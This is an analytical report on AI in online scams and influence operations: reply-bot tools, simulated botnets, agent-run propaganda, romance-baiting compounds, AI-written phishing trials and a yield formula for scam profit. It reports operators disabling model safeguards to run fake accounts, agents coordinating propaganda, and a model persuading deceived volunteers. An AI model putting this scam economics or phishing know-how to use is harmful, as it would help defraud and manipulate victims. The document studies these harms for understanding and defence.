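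### Reply tools

People who want a reply bot can now use ready-made software instead of building one. Such programs are called "reply guy tools", after the internet slang for a man who answers everything a stranger posts. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) had just learned the name when he complained in February 2026 about AI bots that answered tweets with "generic, banal commentary slop", often followed by a question to keep the conversation going.

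These products vary in how much work they leave to the customer. AlternativeTo's *XreplyAI* describes a browser tool, priced at $5 to $10 a month, that drafts replies in the style of a user's old tweets. The user chooses the tweet, edits the draft and posts it, so the tool is closer to a writing assistant than a bot. Johnson's *Replyal* advertises software that finds trending tweets and sends replies around the clock, with pauses meant to look human.

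A third product, ReplyHunt, searches for keywords much as a trigger bot does. SourceForge lists its prices as $29 a month for 100 replies, $199 for 1,000 and $1,499 for 10,000, or 15 to 29 cents per reply. Techpoint Africa reported a payout rate of $8.50 per million verified views, at which a 15-cent reply would need about 17,600 verified views to pay for itself. X has stopped paying for replies, so customers presumably expect to make money from new followers or by selling something.

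The listings show what is for sale, but little about how many people use it. The Chrome Web Store page for *Reply Guy*, a browser agent that scans the timeline and writes replies in the user's voice, showed seven users, and ReplyHunt had no reviews. Many operators may use private software instead, and spammers have little reason to review their tools in public.

Automatic replies aren't necessarily abusive. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X launches API for business chatbot accounts* that X now lets companies build automated accounts that answer customers' questions. Customers choose to contact these chatbots, whereas a reply tool interrupts strangers, usually under the name and picture of somebody who may not have read their posts.

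### Simulated botnets

Researchers rarely know for certain which accounts on a real platform are run by language models, so some create their own. In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) added 1,000 bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to the recorded activity of 1,907 real Reddit users on six news forums. Each bot had a persona, a goal and a memory of its earlier posts, and the model decided whether to post, comment or keep browsing. The bots' task was to spread disinformation about three news topics while discussing ordinary news.

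A detector that relied only on text was right 50.8% of the time, less than the roughly 66% it would have scored by calling every account human. The most successful detector also analysed who had replied to whom, and was right 89.9% of the time.

That higher figure is partly due to the design of the simulation. The human activity was a recording, so bots could reply to people but no person ever replied to a bot, and a program could use that lack of replies to identify the bots. When Qiao and colleagues reversed the direction of some interactions to imitate people answering bots, detection became less accurate at first, but it improved again when they reversed more of them. In three older Twitter datasets, interactions from people to bots made up 0%, 2.4% and 14.7% of the total. A lack of human responses may therefore help identify many real bots, but it would not identify a reply bot that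 succeeds in starting conversations.

*Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?* (Ng and Carley, 2025) compared generated accounts with real ones on a larger scale. Ng and Carley wrote 169 personas for an imaginary dispute over a song contest and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini expand them into 45,745 accounts, which produced 77,037 tweets. The comparison data came from about 200 million X users.

| Average per post | Generated bots | Real bots | Real people |
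|---|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Positive words | 0.003 | 2.88 | 3.10 |
| Negative words | 0.01 | 1.56 | 1.59 |
| Hashtags | 1.93 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Mentions of other users | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.10 |

Real bots were very close to real people on these measures, while the generated bots differed from both. The generated bots talked about themselves, overused hashtags and showed almost no emotion. Their networks were star-shaped, with accounts clustered around a few central ones, whereas real people's networks were more tangled. Ng and Carley note that such flat posts would probably attract little engagement.

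Much of this reflects how the researchers built the simulation. A fixed rule determined which accounts interacted, and the instructions encouraged hashtags. When the researchers added sample tweets to the instructions, positive words rose from almost zero to 0.53 per post, still less than a fifth of the human figure. Some random interactions made the network look more natural, but its measurements still differed from those of real networks. The experiment tested one small model from 2025, so a detector built around these differences could easily fail against a newer model or a more careful operator.

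### Agents that run the whole account

In the fox8 botnet, ordinary software probably decided when to post and ChatGPT supplied the words. An AI agent can do both, because it can operate other software and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. This could remove most of the remaining work of running an account.

The strongest evidence that anyone has tried this outside a laboratory comes from political campaigns. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), published in the New York Times in September 2026, described operations by Iran, China and groups in Israel that used Chinese open-weight models. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, then filled them with false posts about politics and current events. In most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that normally stop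 a model from doing this. Turning them off would also have prevented refusals like those that exposed fox8.

The information comes from US officials who weren't authorised to speak publicly and from security researchers who knew of the campaigns. They described the operations as crude. People still chose the goals but did little of the day-to-day running of the accounts.

Other evidence suggests that this isn't yet common. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* tracked Russian and Chinese influence accounts on X over three years and found between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts for each country, with no major increase. Operators were reusing old accounts instead of having agents open new ones, either because they lacked the skills or because X's defences were good enough to stop them. The two reports don't necessarily conflict, because the company's figures leave out accounts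 run by Iran and the Israeli groups, accounts on other platforms, and any it failed to recognise.

USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes simulated agents that received a common goal and a list of teammates. Without further human direction, they wrote their own posts, copied approaches that had worked for other agents and repeated each other's messages. Every post was slightly different, so a search for copied text would miss the connection. But the agents didn't have to get past a real platform's sign-up checks or win over real users.

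Some experiments have let agents run accounts openly. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) analysed 7 million posts from Chirper.ai, a social network on which about 32,000 active agents chose for themselves when to post, reply or follow. The agents in *OpenLife* (2026) also had their own accounts, but they mostly reacted to messages from people and other agents and seldom started anything themselves. This would be a handicap for an account that has to build an audience from nothing, but it matters less for a reply bot, which responds to other people's posts.

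The timing of an account's posts may help show whether a person is still involved. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and measured how much the gaps between each account's posts varied relative to their average length. Regular gaps suggested that an agent was running by itself, and irregular gaps suggested that a person was intervening. The accounts with irregular gaps posted mostly promotions and spam, while those with regular gaps covered a broader range of technical, philosophical and social subjects. This suggests that people were still involved in much of the advertising, although an operator could also produce irregular gaps by adding random pauses.

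## How a romance or investment scam is organised and which steps models now do

A romance-baiting scammer has to keep a stranger talking for weeks and then collect the money, whereas a reply bot only has to put one message in front of them. The scam therefore takes writers, managers, technicians and money launderers. Much of what outsiders know about this work comes from people who have done it, often against their will.

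*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews conducted between 2022 and 2025 with 145 insiders from Southeast Asian scam operations and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and spoke only to people who were physically safe and mentally stable enough to take part. The victims came from a Chinese support group.

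The researchers took notes instead of recording the interviews, to protect the interviewees. Two researchers separately sorted the same set of interviews by theme and largely agreed (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.82). This suggests they read the notes consistently, but the sample still leaves out anyone who was in danger at the time.

### From first message to last payment

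Gressel and colleagues call the three stages hook, line and sinker. OpenAI uses ping, zing and sting for the purposes a message can serve, so a single text can be both ping and zing.

The contact stage starts with a persona, a script, and phone numbers and identities that managers buy from data brokers. Low-level workers use these to open accounts and write to strangers, for example by pretending to have the wrong number. When somebody answers, the worker asks about their job, family, daily routine and experience of investing. The team drops people who have little money, seldom reply or remain suspicious, and workers move the rest to an encrypted messaging app, where the original platform can no longer monitor the conversation.

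Gressel and colleagues do not report how many people drop out, but one worker's records suggest that most do almost immediately. In Associated Press' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to Myanmar, describes posing as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella. The records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people from at least 17 countries in a month. At nearly 1,700 people a day, he could have had real conversations with only a small fraction of them.

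In the trust stage, workers send frequent personal messages and gradually mention their persona's success with investments. One of Gressel's interviewees played a businesswoman in her thirties in the beauty industry, because most men wouldn't ask about the details of her work. Managers supplied scripts and trained workers to give victims "emotional value". Amerhauser and Goodwin (2026) note in *A World of Deceit* that a personal connection lets criminal networks take more money from one person, which helps explain why some networks are prepared to spend weeks building one.

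Other operators are less patient. Koorimannil had four days to make each victim fall in love, whereas Gressel's interviewees described weeks or months.

A scam can continue after the victim expresses doubt. One victim told the researchers that she had long refused to invest. The scammer praised her caution, then suggested that she help manage his account and decide for herself how much to invest. He began to talk about moving to the same city and building a life together, and she gradually gave in.

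Once a victim trusts the persona, the worker passes the conversation to senior staff for the extraction stage. The senior staff introduce a fake investment platform, show early profits and often allow a small withdrawal before pressing for larger sums. They continue until the victim runs out of money or stops responding.

Accounts differ on how much victims lose. Gressel and colleagues write that losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Jakarta Post's *Inside the economics of Southeast Asia's scam centers* (2026), an opinion article based on one worker's experience, puts the first payment at around $250 and the usual total at a few thousand. The two accounts may describe different operations. People with ruinous losses are also more likely to join a support group, which is where Gressel and colleagues found the victims in their study.

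### Why managers keep the last stage

Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans drawn by trafficking survivors and staff numbers confirmed by the division's human resources employees. About 260 of the staff (87%) contacted victims and built their trust. The other 40 or so took the victims' money, laundered it, managed the division or ran its technical systems.

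The 87% is a headcount from one site and doesn't measure how much of each person's work a model could do, although the paper's abstract presents it as the share of scam labour that would be easy to automate. The same basic division of labour also appears in the network that OpenAI caught targeting Indonesian men, which had departments called "Lead Generation", "Reception Team" and "Supervisor Team".

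Insiders said senior staff handle extraction because it is short and one mistake can waste weeks of work. They added that victims raise objections no script covers, and that somebody also has to run the fake platform, invent transactions and move the money. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep handling extraction even if models take over the earlier stages.

Another reason for the handover, which the paper doesn't discuss, may be that a captive worker who handled payments could steal the money or warn the victim. One worker said he didn't know how the company took people's money, because he always transferred the account to another team. Most of the 145 insiders had probably never worked on extraction either, which limits what can be learned about it from the interviews. The paper gives the number who described the handover as all 145 in one place and 127 in another.

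### What workers use models for

From the second half of 2024, the researchers asked specifically about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed in that period reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Thirty said they had been told to reach it through a VPN. Managers had told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

Gressel and colleagues classed a use as "routine" if at least 75% of these interviewees reported it and as "emerging" if fewer than 35% did. Three text tasks were routine:

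- translating messages into and out of the victim's language
- rewriting rough drafts in a particular style, such as that of an upper-class professional
- drafting replies from a pasted chat history

One worker who spoke no English preferred ChatGPT to Google Translate because it could write in different emotional tones.

The emerging uses came closer to automation. Some operations generated varied opening messages or gave workers collections of instructions that had worked well. Others were testing systems in which a model drafted replies to several victims at once, so that one worker could handle more of them. Some already used bots to send greetings and had people take over when somebody replied. Nobody described a model that ran the whole trust stage or a complete scam.

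A sample of thirty-four people is too small to show how common these practices are across the industry, but other evidence also suggests that scammers mostly added models to their existing routines. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a network, apparently in Cambodia, that used AI to work more efficiently and make fewer errors. Reuters' *ChatGPT was used 'to help scammers do their thing'* (2025) describes the experience of Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who spent four months in KK Park, a compound in Myanmar, after accepting what he thought was a customer service job in Thailand.

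Software companies have since built some of these functions into products. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) examined two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they used. C4ADS, a nonprofit that studies security and crime, conducted the investigation with the Associated Press.

One program connected users to four translation services covering more than 100 languages, and supervisors could read the chats in Chinese. It also included a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that stored information about a profession and suggested suitable replies, which could help a worker with little education pose as an expert. A separate suite, 007TG, brought conversations from 15 platforms into one window, generated automatic replies and could show whether a colleague had already contacted the same person.

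Di Girolamo's evidence comes largely from the products' code and advertising, so it is better evidence of what the products could do than of how often scammers used each function. The company behind 007TG announced in December 2025 that it was shutting down. According to the Associated Press, buyers of the two sets of tools took in tens of millions of dollars, but that figure doesn't show how much the buyers would have made without the tools.

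Koorimannil used software of this kind to chat with more than 100 people at a time. This resembles the parallel chats that Gressel and colleagues classed as emerging. But scam workers were already managing dozens of conversations by hand, so a high number alone isn't proof that a model wrote the replies. The clearest example of automation is still the network that targeted Indonesian men, where a human "mentor" took over from the partly automated receptionist to demand money.

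When a victim wants to see the person they are talking to, scammers need more than text. They used to depend on brief appearances by stand-ins, and some still do, but face-swapping software had become routine among the 34 interviewees. In one all-male team that posed as soldiers, workers made video calls from a particular laptop that replaced their faces, so several men could share a persona. The researchers' category also includes altered voices, though most of the examples involve faces. The calls were rare and short, and served mainly to make the next few weeks of messages believable.

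### Whether people are still cheaper

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to further automation, because trafficked labour was cheaper than using models through an API. The paper gives no figures for either. Providers normally charge API users for all the text a model reads and writes, whereas an ordinary ChatGPT account is free or has a fixed monthly price. This may be one reason workers copied and pasted text from ChatGPT instead of using an API.

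Whether a model costs less than a captive worker depends heavily on the price of tokens, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a worker sends 1,000 replies a day, and for each one a model has to process 3,000 tokens of instructions and earlier messages. At $3 per million tokens, processing those 3 million tokens would cost $9 a day, which could well be more than a compound spends on a captive's food and bed. If the price fell by 90%, the cost would be 90 cents, and the captive would probably be more expensive.

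However, both costs look small beside the money that workers bring in. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), cites estimates of at least 300,000 scam workers and an industry worth more than $43.8 billion a year in the Mekong region. Together, these imply about $146,000 per worker per year, or $400 a day. Both estimates are rough and may not cover exactly the same area, but a Bangladeshi survivor described a contract that required him to make a similar amount, $200,000 in profit in 18 months, or about $365 a day.

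If these figures are roughly right, saving a few dollars a day matters much less than whether a model persuades more victims than a worker does. Gressel and colleagues examined trust in a separate seven-day experiment. Price may have mattered more in 2024 and 2025 because operators were still unsure whether automated conversations would succeed.

Captives can also be worth money in ways that a model can't. The UN report includes these examples:

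| Purpose | Amount | Who was expected to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for recruiting a worker | $300–500, or up to $2,000 elsewhere | The compound |
| One painkiller | $50 | The worker |
| "Bill" for recruitment and living costs before release | More than $3,000 in one case, $4,500 in another | The worker |
| Ransom | $30,000 in one case, with reports of up to $100,000 | The worker or their family |

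One of Gressel's interviewees said his family had paid $40,000 to get him out of Myanmar. That ransom would cover the imaginary model's $9 daily fee for more than 12 years.

Gressel and colleagues noted in 2025 that API prices were falling, and expected this to speed up automation. Cheaper models have probably weakened the argument that automation costs too much since then, but scam operations still want workers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in or around Poipet, Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to victims, and to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs with flights, meals and accommodation included. In July 2026, the UN's migration agency warned that its caseload of people trafficked into scam centres was growing, according to Associated Press' *Criminal gangs increasingly lure people to work in online scam centers* (2026).

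This doesn't rule out automation, because an expanding business can hire more people and also use models more. A low-paid worker with a ChatGPT account may be more profitable than a worker or a model alone.

### Forced labour in the compounds

The UN human rights office interviewed 19 survivors in 2025 and reviewed testimony from dozens more. The group is too small to show how common each abuse is, but all 19 had experienced or witnessed severe mistreatment amounting to torture. Managers beat workers who missed their targets, held them in water for hours or shut them in dark rooms for days. One Thai survivor had a target of $9,500 a day. Failure could mean a fine, a beating or sale to a harsher compound.

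Survivors described working more than 16 hours a day, and sometimes 19, for a month or longer without a day off. Most said managers had confiscated their passports. Many received some pay, but nobody got the full salary they were promised, and deductions and fines kept increasing their debts. Women reported sexual abuse by managers and other workers, and men reported sexual humiliation as a punishment.

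Amnesty International's *I was someone else's property* identifies at least 53 compounds in Cambodia where abuses including slavery and child labour took place. The organisation accuses the Cambodian government of acquiescing in the abuses. It interviewed 58 survivors, including Lisa, who was 18 when traffickers took her across the border from Thailand. According to Amnesty, her captors moved her between seven compounds in 11 months and tortured her after she tried to escape.

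Nearly three-quarters of the survivors in the UN interviews found or heard about the job through someone they trusted. Some of those contacts didn't know the offer was false, but others did, including one man's roommate and one woman's sister. Some compounds offered workers money or the chance of release if they brought in replacements.

Di Girolamo also argues that scam offices no longer need people fluent in the victim's language, which would let them recruit from a wider pool. The UN report describes recruitment spreading beyond highly educated, multilingual workers, although 58% of its 19 interviewees had a graduate degree. Yet the migration agency says many of the people it sees are educated English speakers. Translation may have widened the pool while leaving language skills useful, especially if a worker has to speak on a call or recognise that a model's reply sounds wrong.

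### What raids and automation could mean for workers

Raids on scam compounds can free thousands of people without stopping the scams. About 7,000 workers left compounds along the border between Thailand and Myanmar in just over two weeks in February 2025, but PBS's *Myanmar has declared a zero tolerance policy for cyberscams* reports that the scams continued. After another crackdown that autumn, satellite images showed at least 25 new compounds deeper inside Myanmar. Fraud operations in Cambodia were still active in November 2026, according to Marketplace's *Behind the scenes of an abandoned cyber-scam compound* (2026).

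Corruption helps explain why scam compounds survive raids. Survivors told the UN that managers learned of raids in advance and hid workers or moved them to other buildings. Observers also described compounds reopening soon afterwards with new recruits.

Workers released from scam centres can go straight into police custody. Many survivors who spoke to the UN had faced immigration detention, fines for overstaying their visas or bans on returning. Charities in Thailand helped 34 people who were arrested after leaving scam centres, some of whom spent years in detention. A Thai court cleared eight of them in July 2025. Southeast Asian governments have agreed on guidelines against punishing trafficking victims for crimes they were forced to commit, but survivors' accounts suggest that officials often don't apply them.

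Gressel and colleagues expect raids to encourage automation, because models can run from anywhere and don't require housing. Scam centres already vary in size, and Amerhauser and Goodwin describe some in apartments, villas and prisons. If a few people with models could do the work of 260, their workplace would be harder for police to spot in satellite images, and traffickers would have less reason to recruit.

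Automating the typing could spare many people from being trafficked, but it wouldn't necessarily help those already inside scam compounds. Operators who no longer need a worker to type can still demand a ransom, sell the worker or use the worker's bank account to launder money. They may also keep fewer workers and assign each one more victims.

Some operators already use AI to help control their staff. One tool in the 007TG suite took screenshots of employees' computers and used models to produce reports on their behaviour. Another tracked changes in the emotions of the people employees were messaging, which could help a manager judge whether an employee was winning their trust. The Poipet network used ChatGPT to keep records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some of its conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts.

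## Whether language models raise what scams earn

A language model could increase a scammer's profit in two quite different ways. It could persuade more people to pay, or it could make conversations so cheap that scammers can afford to pursue people who will probably never pay. A simple formula keeps the two apart:

profit = N × [r × (q × A − k) − c]

Scammers contact N people, and a share r of them reply. Each person who replies has a probability q of eventually paying, and a paying victim loses an amount A. Each first contact costs c, and each conversation costs k.

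### When a conversation pays for itself

A conversation is profitable on average only if the chance of payment, q, is higher than the cost of the conversation, k, divided by the amount a victim pays, A. For example, if victims pay $2,000 each and a conversation costs $30 in labour, scammers lose money on anyone with less than a 1.5% chance of paying. If software cuts the cost to $1, the threshold falls to 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

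Suppose 10,000 people reply to the first message. A hundred of them have a 5% chance of paying, 900 have a 1% chance and the other 9,000 have a 0.1% chance. If each conversation costs $30, only the first hundred are worth pursuing, and the scammers can expect five victims and a profit of $7,000. If each costs $1, everybody is worth pursuing, and the scammers can expect 23 victims and a profit of $36,000.

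The 18 extra victims in this example are people the scammers would previously have done better to ignore, and nobody became easier to persuade. Even if the model were less persuasive than the person it replaced, and halved everyone's chance of paying, the operation would still make $13,000. If the model were equally persuasive, average takings per conversation would fall from $100 to $4.60, so a falling success rate doesn't mean that a scam is becoming less profitable.

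The $1 figure is optimistic for romance-baiting scams, where senior staff still handle the extraction stage. But they deal only with the few people who get that far, so most of the saving would remain. The cost of first contact is a bigger obstacle. In the example, the average reply is worth $3.60 after the cost of the conversation. If 1% of people reply, the scammers can spend at most 3.6 cents contacting each person without losing money.

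A language model does little to lower that cost. Gressel and colleagues report that scam operations often pay $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind a single profile. To recover $70 at 3.6 cents per contact, a profile would have to reach more than 1,900 people before the platform closed it.

### Why an absurd message can pay

The example also assumes that scammers know which people are worth pursuing. If they couldn't tell and spent $30 on each of the 10,000, they would lose $254,000. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that false positives, which make many detection systems unworkable, are a problem for scammers too. For a scammer, a false positive is a person who takes up time and pays nothing.

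Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, analyses how scammers choose targets using ROC curves, which plot the share of bad prospects a selection rule lets through against the share of good ones it catches. When good prospects are rare, letting through even a small share of the bad ones leads to more wasted conversations than profitable ones. Scammers then have to be so selective that they also miss most of the people they could have robbed.

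An absurd opening message screens out skeptics, because most people delete an email about a fortune in Nigeria and the few who answer are unusually likely to believe the rest of the story. According to Bitdefender's *The more ridiculous the Nigerian scam*, Herley concluded that a less outlandish email would attract more replies, including more from promising targets, but earn less overall.

This depends on the cost of a conversation, as the same illustrative figures show. Suppose only 70 people reply to the absurd message, 50 from the group with a 5% chance of paying and 20 from the group with a 0.1% chance.

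| Strategy | Conversations | Profit at $30 each | Profit at $1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible message, pursue everyone who replies | 10,000 | −$254,000 | $36,000 |
| Plausible message, somehow pick out the best 100 | 100 | $7,000 | $9,900 |
| Absurd message, pursue everyone who replies | 70 | $2,940 | $4,970 |

*(Before the cost of first contact.)*

When a conversation costs $30, the absurd message is the only one of the three that makes money without any skill in choosing targets. At $1, the plausible message earns about seven times as much. Cheap conversations therefore remove scammers' reason to sound ridiculous, and people lose one of the easiest signs of a scam.

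Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Beginners may copy a familiar format that costs them nothing, while a smaller number of better emails may make most of the money. The objection weakens Herley's explanation of why emails that mention Nigeria are common, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that explanation. Romance-baiting operations already open with plausible messages and pay workers to sort likely victims from the rest, so cheaper conversations would help this kind of operation most.

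### Seven days with a person and a model

Gressel and colleagues ran the closest test so far of whether a model is also more persuasive. They simulated the trust stage of a romance-baiting scam, telling volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, without knowing that one was a language model. The conversations were platonic, and an ethics board approved the deception.

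Both partners followed a daily agenda that the researchers had adapted from scam playbooks. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. The model partner ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with additional software to handle its memory and the timing of its messages. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

The volunteers trusted the model more, giving it a significantly higher overall score on a set of standard trust questionnaires (p = 0.007, meaning a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the two were equally trusted). The gap was clearest in emotional trust. The model's lead was too small to rule out chance on how reliable the partner seemed and on a scale designed for trust in online settings. The volunteers also sent the model 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called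 the conversations "almost addictive".

Only 22 volunteers completed the study. Ten of them (46%) installed an app when the model asked, and four (18%) did when the person asked. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but on a standard exact test for paired answers, a gap of six people passes the usual 5% threshold only if all four who installed the person's app also installed the model's.

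The human partners also recommended a different app from the model, a puzzle game rather than a productivity tool, and used a different pretext. Some volunteers may just have preferred the productivity tool. The trust scores don't have this weakness, so they are the better evidence.

The human partners were also amateurs who took part during their normal working day, had never made a living from manipulation and didn't face a beating if they failed. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably do better, which would narrow the gap. But a worker handling dozens of chats may be less attentive than a university employee with a few. Much of the model's advantage may have come from always being available and showing interest, which would also benefit a real scam operation.

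The volunteers had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the experiment couldn't measure how many people would have stopped replying. Ten of the 32 who started the main study withdrew, which the researchers attributed to lack of time or interest. In a real scam, they would count as failures. The 22 who stayed came mostly from a university community, and nobody asked them for money. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending a stranger one's savings. It would therefore be wrong to use 46% as q in the formula, or to assume that a model would multiply q by the same factor of two and a half.

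After the researchers revealed that one partner was a model, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight, since several volunteers had been suspicious during the week but had accepted the model's excuses. The result still suggests that someone who knew to look for a model could have noticed the signs.

### Trials of AI-written phishing

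A phishing email tries to get the recipient to open a link, often to a page that steals passwords, and spear phishing tailors the message to one person. Phishing is easier to study because researchers can send the emails to many people and count the clicks. These trials give some evidence about the formula's r, the response to a first message, but they don't measure q or A.

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) compared generic emails, emails written by GPT, and emails that people designed using a set of expert rules called the V-Triad. The V-Triad emails clearly did best. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested software that looked up each target, built a profile and wrote the email without human help. The software did as well as human experts.

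The largest of these trials, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), included all 7,741 employees of a German university as part of the university's regular security training.

| Trial | People | Clicked generic email | Clicked AI-written email | Clicked expert's email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
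| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 101 | 12% | 54% (personalised) | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | 7,741 | about 4% | 10% (personalised) | 24% |

Human help added little in the 2024 trial, where 56% clicked on AI-written emails that a person had also worked on, compared with 54% for emails written by AI alone. The trial divided 101 people into four groups, or about 25 per group if the groups were similar in size. The gap between 54% and the control group's 12% is too large to be due to chance. It is much less certain that the model matched the experts, because groups that small could hide a real difference of 20 percentage points or more. The control emails were also arbitrary, while the AI-written ones were personal, so the trial measured the value of personalisation as well as AI.

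The German trial partly separates the effect of using a model from the effect of personalisation, because it included a generic email written by a model. That email drew clicks from 3.7% of recipients, compared with 4.1% for a generic email written by a person, so using a model to write the same message for everyone brought no benefit. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate.

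That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of personalisation. Only people with information about them online could receive a personalised email, while most generic emails went to people without any. People with an online presence were also more likely to click on generic emails. Among those with the least information online, 12.7% clicked on a personalised email and 7.6% on the model's generic one. Among those with the most, 6.3% and 5.6% did. The generic figures each come from only about 100 people, but personalisation probably came closer to doubling the click rate than tripling it.

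Oddly, the people with the most information online were the hardest to fool. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more information about a person, they reused fewer specific details and strayed further from that person's actual interests. These people may also have been more wary, although they responded only slightly less to the generic emails than others did.

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that more personal detail is always better. In the study, 180 American workers judged AI-written emails with four levels of personal information, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. With each additional level, the odds that participants said they would click rose by 28%, but the emails were rated only 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale. Details that matched a person's routine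 helped, while wrong or vague details made people suspicious, as did requests that would normally come through another channel. The participants knew every email was fake, so their answers don't show what they would do with real emails.

A criminal could probably now write more effective phishing emails than the German ones. Czybik and colleagues used small open-weight models, all far weaker than the best ones available at the end of 2026, and the university had warned its staff to expect phishing. However, the test also favored the emails in one way, because the university's spam filter was set to let them through.

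The models' clear advantage was their lower cost. A security researcher spent seven minutes on each handwritten email, five on research and two on writing. The automated emails cost about 3 cents each, or 30 cents per click. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, the handwritten emails would have cost about $14.50 per click, even though they were more than twice as effective. At $1 an hour, they would have cost about 48 cents per click. Automation therefore saves a scammer a lot of money if they pay normal wages, but only a modest amount if they use forced labour.

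### Why a click is not a loss

All these trials end when the target clicks a link, for good ethical reasons. Someone who clicks may still close the page, refuse to enter a password or have a bank that blocks the payment. A social scammer has even more to do between the first reply and the first payment.

Extra clicks may also be worth less than the original ones. A better email attracts people who would have ignored a worse one, and some of them will become suspicious at the next step, making them what Herley calls false positives. If a model doubles the number of replies but the new respondents are half as likely to pay, revenue rises by only 50%.

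Official complaints show that the number of contacts is only weakly related to the money lost. In 2025 the FBI received 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing, more than about any other crime, with an average loss of about $1,100. The 72,984 complaints about investment fraud had an average loss of about $118,500. However, phishing can be the first step in a crime that the FBI records under another heading.

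### Scams that buy AI tools

Blockchain records come closer to measuring what scams earn. Cryptocurrency payments leave a public trace, which the analysis company Chainalysis uses to estimate how much each scam operation receives and to identify some of what its operators buy. Burns Koven (2026) presented the company's comparison to a US Senate committee in January, in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*. Scams with visible payments to Chinese AI vendors took in $3.2 million each on average, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for scams without such payments. Their median daily revenue was $4,838, compared with $518.

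This comparison has an obvious selection problem. Large, well-organised operations can afford more tools of every kind than new scammers with no income, and they would probably take more money even without AI. The comparison may therefore show that successful scams are more likely to buy AI, rather than that AI increases what they earn.

Other figures in the testimony make selection a plausible explanation. Scams that bought phishing kits, ready-made packages of fake websites and messages, were 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams. Those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. The buyers were probably professionals, and many of the scams in the comparison group probably barely operated, since buying accounts is unlikely to multiply a scammer's income by 238. If differences between scammers can produce gaps that large, the 4.5-fold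 gap for AI tools is weak evidence that the tools raised earnings much.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of automated text, because the vendors sold face-swapping software and deepfakes as well as language models. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels. A scammer who pays for a chatbot with a bank card, or uses a free account, would be counted in the group without a link to AI. This error works in the opposite direction from selection and could hide part of any real effect.

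Scams linked to AI vendors received an average of 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for other scams. This ratio of about nine is almost the same as the ratio for daily revenue. Dividing revenue by transfers gives roughly $138 per transfer for the first group and $133 for the second. This calculation is crude because it divides a median by an average, but it suggests that the scams with AI links collected more payments rather than larger ones.

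Burns Koven infers from the larger number of transfers that AI helps scammers manage more victims at once, and infers from the higher revenue that AI makes the larger scams more persuasive. The first inference fits the yield formula, in which more people are worth pursuing when conversations cost less. The second has less support, because more transfers would raise revenue even if the scams were no more persuasive. An operation that hired more staff would also have more transfers and higher revenue, even without AI.

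A fairer test would follow the same operations before and after their first purchase from an AI vendor, and compare them with others growing at a similar rate. Payment records might make this possible, although an operation about to expand may buy AI tools and hire more people in the same month.

### What official loss figures can show

The FBI recorded $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, from just over a million complaints. Complaints that mentioned AI made up 2.2% of the total (22,364) and 4.3% of the losses ($893 million).

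Complaints that mentioned AI had an average loss of about $40,000, compared with $20,000 for the rest, but most of that gap comes from the type of crime. Investment fraud, which involves very large losses, made up 19% of the AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Within individual crime types, losses were not consistently higher for complaints that mentioned AI.

| Type of complaint | Average loss, AI mentioned | Average loss, AI not mentioned |
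|---|---|---|
| Investment | $145,000 | $117,000 |
| Confidence/romance | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Tech/customer support | $34,000 | $45,000 |
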